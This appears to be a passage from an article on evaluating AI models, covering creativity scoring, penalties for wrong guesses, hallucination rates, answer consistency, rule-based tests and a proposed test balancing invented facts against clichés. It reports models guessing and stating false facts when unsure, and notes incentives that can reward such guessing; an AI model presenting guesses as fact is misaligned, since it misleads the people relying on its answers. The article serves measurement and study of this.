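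CREATE also shows why it helps to judge creativity in parts. Three model judges scored the same outputs from six models (counting GPT-5 mini's three levels of reasoning effort as separate models). When they judged specificity and truth separately and a program combined the results, all three ranked GPT-5 first. When they rated creativity from 1 to 5 instead, one ranked it third, one fourth and one fifth. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the judges' agreement was 0.76 with the first method and 0.31 with the second.

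A model can also score low on CREATE because it is cautious. Gemini 3.1 Pro did badly partly because it tended to leave out links that might be false. Adding "be creative" to the prompt changed little. GPT-4.1's score rose from 9.4 to 9.9, and its average number of true chains from 6.0 to 6.2. Asking it for different answers after its first attempt raised the score to 13.8.

### Making wrong guesses cost something

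Most factual tests don't penalise wrong answers, which encourages guessing. Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model how confident it should be before it answers, and taking off points for errors to match. If the threshold is *t*, a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points. A model whose answer has a probability *p* of being right can expect

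*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

points, which is positive only if *p* is greater than *t*.

With a threshold of 75%, a wrong answer loses 3 points. A model that is 80% sure would average 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points by answering, so it should answer. A model that is 70% sure would average 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2 points, so it should say that it doesn't know. If a model is 30% sure that a village church dates from 1843, guessing would average 0.3 points on an ordinary test and −1.8 points with this penalty.

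Artificial Analysis (2025), a company that compares AI models, launched its AA-Omniscience test with a similar argument. The company accepts that trying things that may fail is useful in some work, such as writing new software features, but thinks a model should never make up facts. The current version, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, has a net score from −100 to 100, which is 0 when right and wrong answers are equally common. That amounts to taking off one point for each error, so guessing raises the expected score whenever the model is more than 50% sure.

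The company also reports a "hallucination rate", which is the share of wrong answers among all responses that were not fully correct, including partial answers and admissions of ignorance. The rate therefore shows how often a model guesses when it doesn't know. In November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) put the rate at 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort. The company's late October figures were 50% for Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

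These rates have fallen sharply in some cases. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that OpenAI's rate on the test's older questions dropped from 92% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% with GPT-6 Astra. In October, it removed questions that had become too easy, so the 59% for the newer GPT-6.2 Astra doesn't mean that OpenAI's models have started guessing more.

The guessing rate differs from the chance that an answer is wrong, though the two are easy to confuse. Suppose one model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly, gets 10 wrong and declines 10. Its guessing rate is 50%, but only 10 of its 90 answers are wrong, or 11%. Another model answers 20 correctly, gets 8 wrong and declines 72. Its guessing rate is 10%, but 8 of its 28 answers are wrong, or 29%. A very small model called LFM3-1.7B has one of the lowest guessing rates on the current test, 8%, though it probably contains little factual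 knowledge.

Claude Fable 5.2 leads on both accuracy (79%) and net score (67). If the net score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, the model got about 12% of the questions wrong, more than half of the 21% it failed to answer correctly. Rewards outside the test may still favour such guessing. According to the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka, accuracy counts for 10% of the company's overall index and not guessing counts for 5%.

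### Right once or right every time

An assistant that answers a question correctly once may get it wrong on the next try, or when a detail changes. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture. The questions form 136 families, each with an original and three close variants.

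Each model answered every question six times. If five of those answers were right, its single-try accuracy on the question was 83%, but the chance that four answers picked from the six were all right was only 5 in 15, or 33%. The strictest score requires four right answers to each of the four questions in a family, so all 16 must be right.

| Model | Right on a single try | Right on all 16 tries in a family |
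|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |

The gap between the first and last models grows from less than 7 points on a single try to 29 points. Refusals explain about 4 points of Claude Opus 5.5's shortfall. On average, about half of the missing consistency came from questions a model got wrong every time, and half from questions it sometimes got right. Repeating a question would therefore expose only some of the errors. Varying the question also helps, because a model that failed one question in a family was only slightly more likely to fail the others.

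In 8% of the wrong answers, the model had answered a familiar version of the question instead of the one asked. For example, it gave the textbook solution to a well-known riddle after someone had changed a key detail, or it accepted a false premise. As in the cipher tests on older models, favoring the typical answer made these models less accurate.

The exam is weak evidence of how often models fail in everyday use, because the researchers kept only questions that at least one of several earlier models had got wrong, and 73% of the wrong answers came from misreading images. A language model classified the causes of the errors, although a second model agreed with 84% of its classifications.

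### Testing against published rules

Researchers can also turn developers' published rules into tests. *SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) split the rules of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google into 118 statements. For each statement, GPT-4.1 wrote prompts that might lead a model to break it, and the researchers selected 20 of them. Models from six companies then answered the prompts, and other models judged whether each answer followed the statement.

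The researchers thought a company's model should at least satisfy that company's rules when the company's own model is the judge. By this standard, Anthropic's models from 2025 or earlier complied in about 82% of tests, compared with 76% for OpenAI's and 64% for Google's from the same period. The researchers chose prompts that ranged from easy to difficult, so these scores aren't compliance rates for ordinary use.

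A judge can also follow the wording of a rule and miss its purpose. One OpenAI rule required the assistant to help prevent imminent harm, but to give only generic safety advice and admit its lack of training. The judges marked several models as non-compliant for responding to an emergency by explaining how to perform CPR. A judge that reads rules this literally might mark a novelist's invented statistics as factual errors, or accept a dull podcast name because it is clear and accurate.

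Ahmed and colleagues tested one statement at a time, so they did not check whether a model can tell which rule applies to which request. A model might pass prompts written to test "be creative" and prompts written to test "avoid factual errors", and still confuse the two rules when a conversation contains both kinds of request. Paired prompts like those suggested for training could catch this.

### A proposed combined test

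No one has published results from the following proposed test. The tester takes one subject at a time and asks the model for facts, fiction and ideas about it, in ways that may lead the model to confuse the three.

| Request | What a good answer does |
|---|---|
| How salty is the sea? | Gives the right figure, about 35 grams of salt per kilogram of seawater |
| Tell me a myth about why the sea is salty, with a plot I won't have heard | Invents freely and avoids the usual plots |
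| Suggest an unusual way to teach children why the sea is salty | Offers an unusual idea based on true facts |
| The question about saltiness again, straight after the myth | Gives the same figure as before |
| Be creative and tell me how salty the sea is | Gives the same figure in an inventive way |
| The request for a myth, after ten factual questions | Is as inventive as before |

The test has two error rates:

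- The *needless invention rate* is the share of factual requests to which the model responds with a false or unsupported claim presented as true.
- The *needless conventionality rate* is the share of requests for something unusual to which the model responds with a stock idea.

To identify stock ideas, the developer collects a hundred responses from several current models to each open request and groups them by main idea. Any idea that appears in more than, say, 5% of the responses counts as stock. A judge then only has to decide whether a new answer uses an idea on the list, so its taste in prose has less influence on the result. The developer should make a new list from the latest models for each test, because clichés change.

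This table shows how many errors three imaginary models make on 100 requests of each kind. For simplicity, only stock ideas count as errors in the teaching suggestions, although a real test would check their facts too.

| Request | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain factual question | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Factual question after a story | 5 | 28 | 2 |
| Factual question with "be creative" | 6 | 22 | 2 |
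| **Needless invention rate** | **5%** | **18%** | **2%** |
| Unusual story | 20 | 20 | 70 |
| Unusual teaching idea | 24 | 50 | 70 |
| Unusual story after factual questions | 22 | 56 | 70 |
| **Needless conventionality rate** | **22%** | **42%** | **70%** |

A and B each made 4 errors on plain questions and 20 on plain story requests, so a developer who used only those requests would find them equally good. The other requests show that B carries the mood of a conversation into its next answer. B got 28 questions wrong after a story but only 4 of the plain questions, so it could otherwise answer at least 24 of those 28.

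Model C gives likely answers to every prompt. Whether it is better than A depends on how much worse an invented fact is than a cliché. If an invented fact is *w* times as bad, A's total penalty is 0.05*w* + 0.22 and C's is 0.02*w* + 0.70, so C is better only when *w* is above 16. A medical service might well choose C, while a writing app would choose A. Developers should therefore publish both rates instead of combining them into one score.

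The test should count "I don't know" separately, since it is neither an invention nor a cliché, and report how often a model says it, because a model that says it to every question is useless. It should also report how often a story ignores the request, or a model could avoid every stock plot by writing nonsense. Graders, whether people or models, need a reliable reference for checking factual answers, and they must know that the false sentences in a myth are part of the fiction.

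Testers should send each request to the model several times, as in *Humanity's First Exam*. The answers to a factual question should agree with each other and with the reference, while the answers to a story request should differ. A guided judge can count how many of the stories are meaningfully different. A model that avoids stock plots by always telling the same story about a weeping whale would pass the first check on its stories but fail this one.

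The number of requests limits how precisely the test can measure error rates. Five errors in 100 are compatible with a true rate from about 2% to 11%, so the differences between A's scores of 4, 5 and 6 on the factual requests could easily be due to chance, while B's jump from 4 to 28 is clearly real. Even a model that made no errors on 300 factual requests could have a true error rate of about 1%. Testers should also keep most of the requests private, as Kelly and colleagues did with 432 of their 544 questions, so that developers can't train a model on the test.
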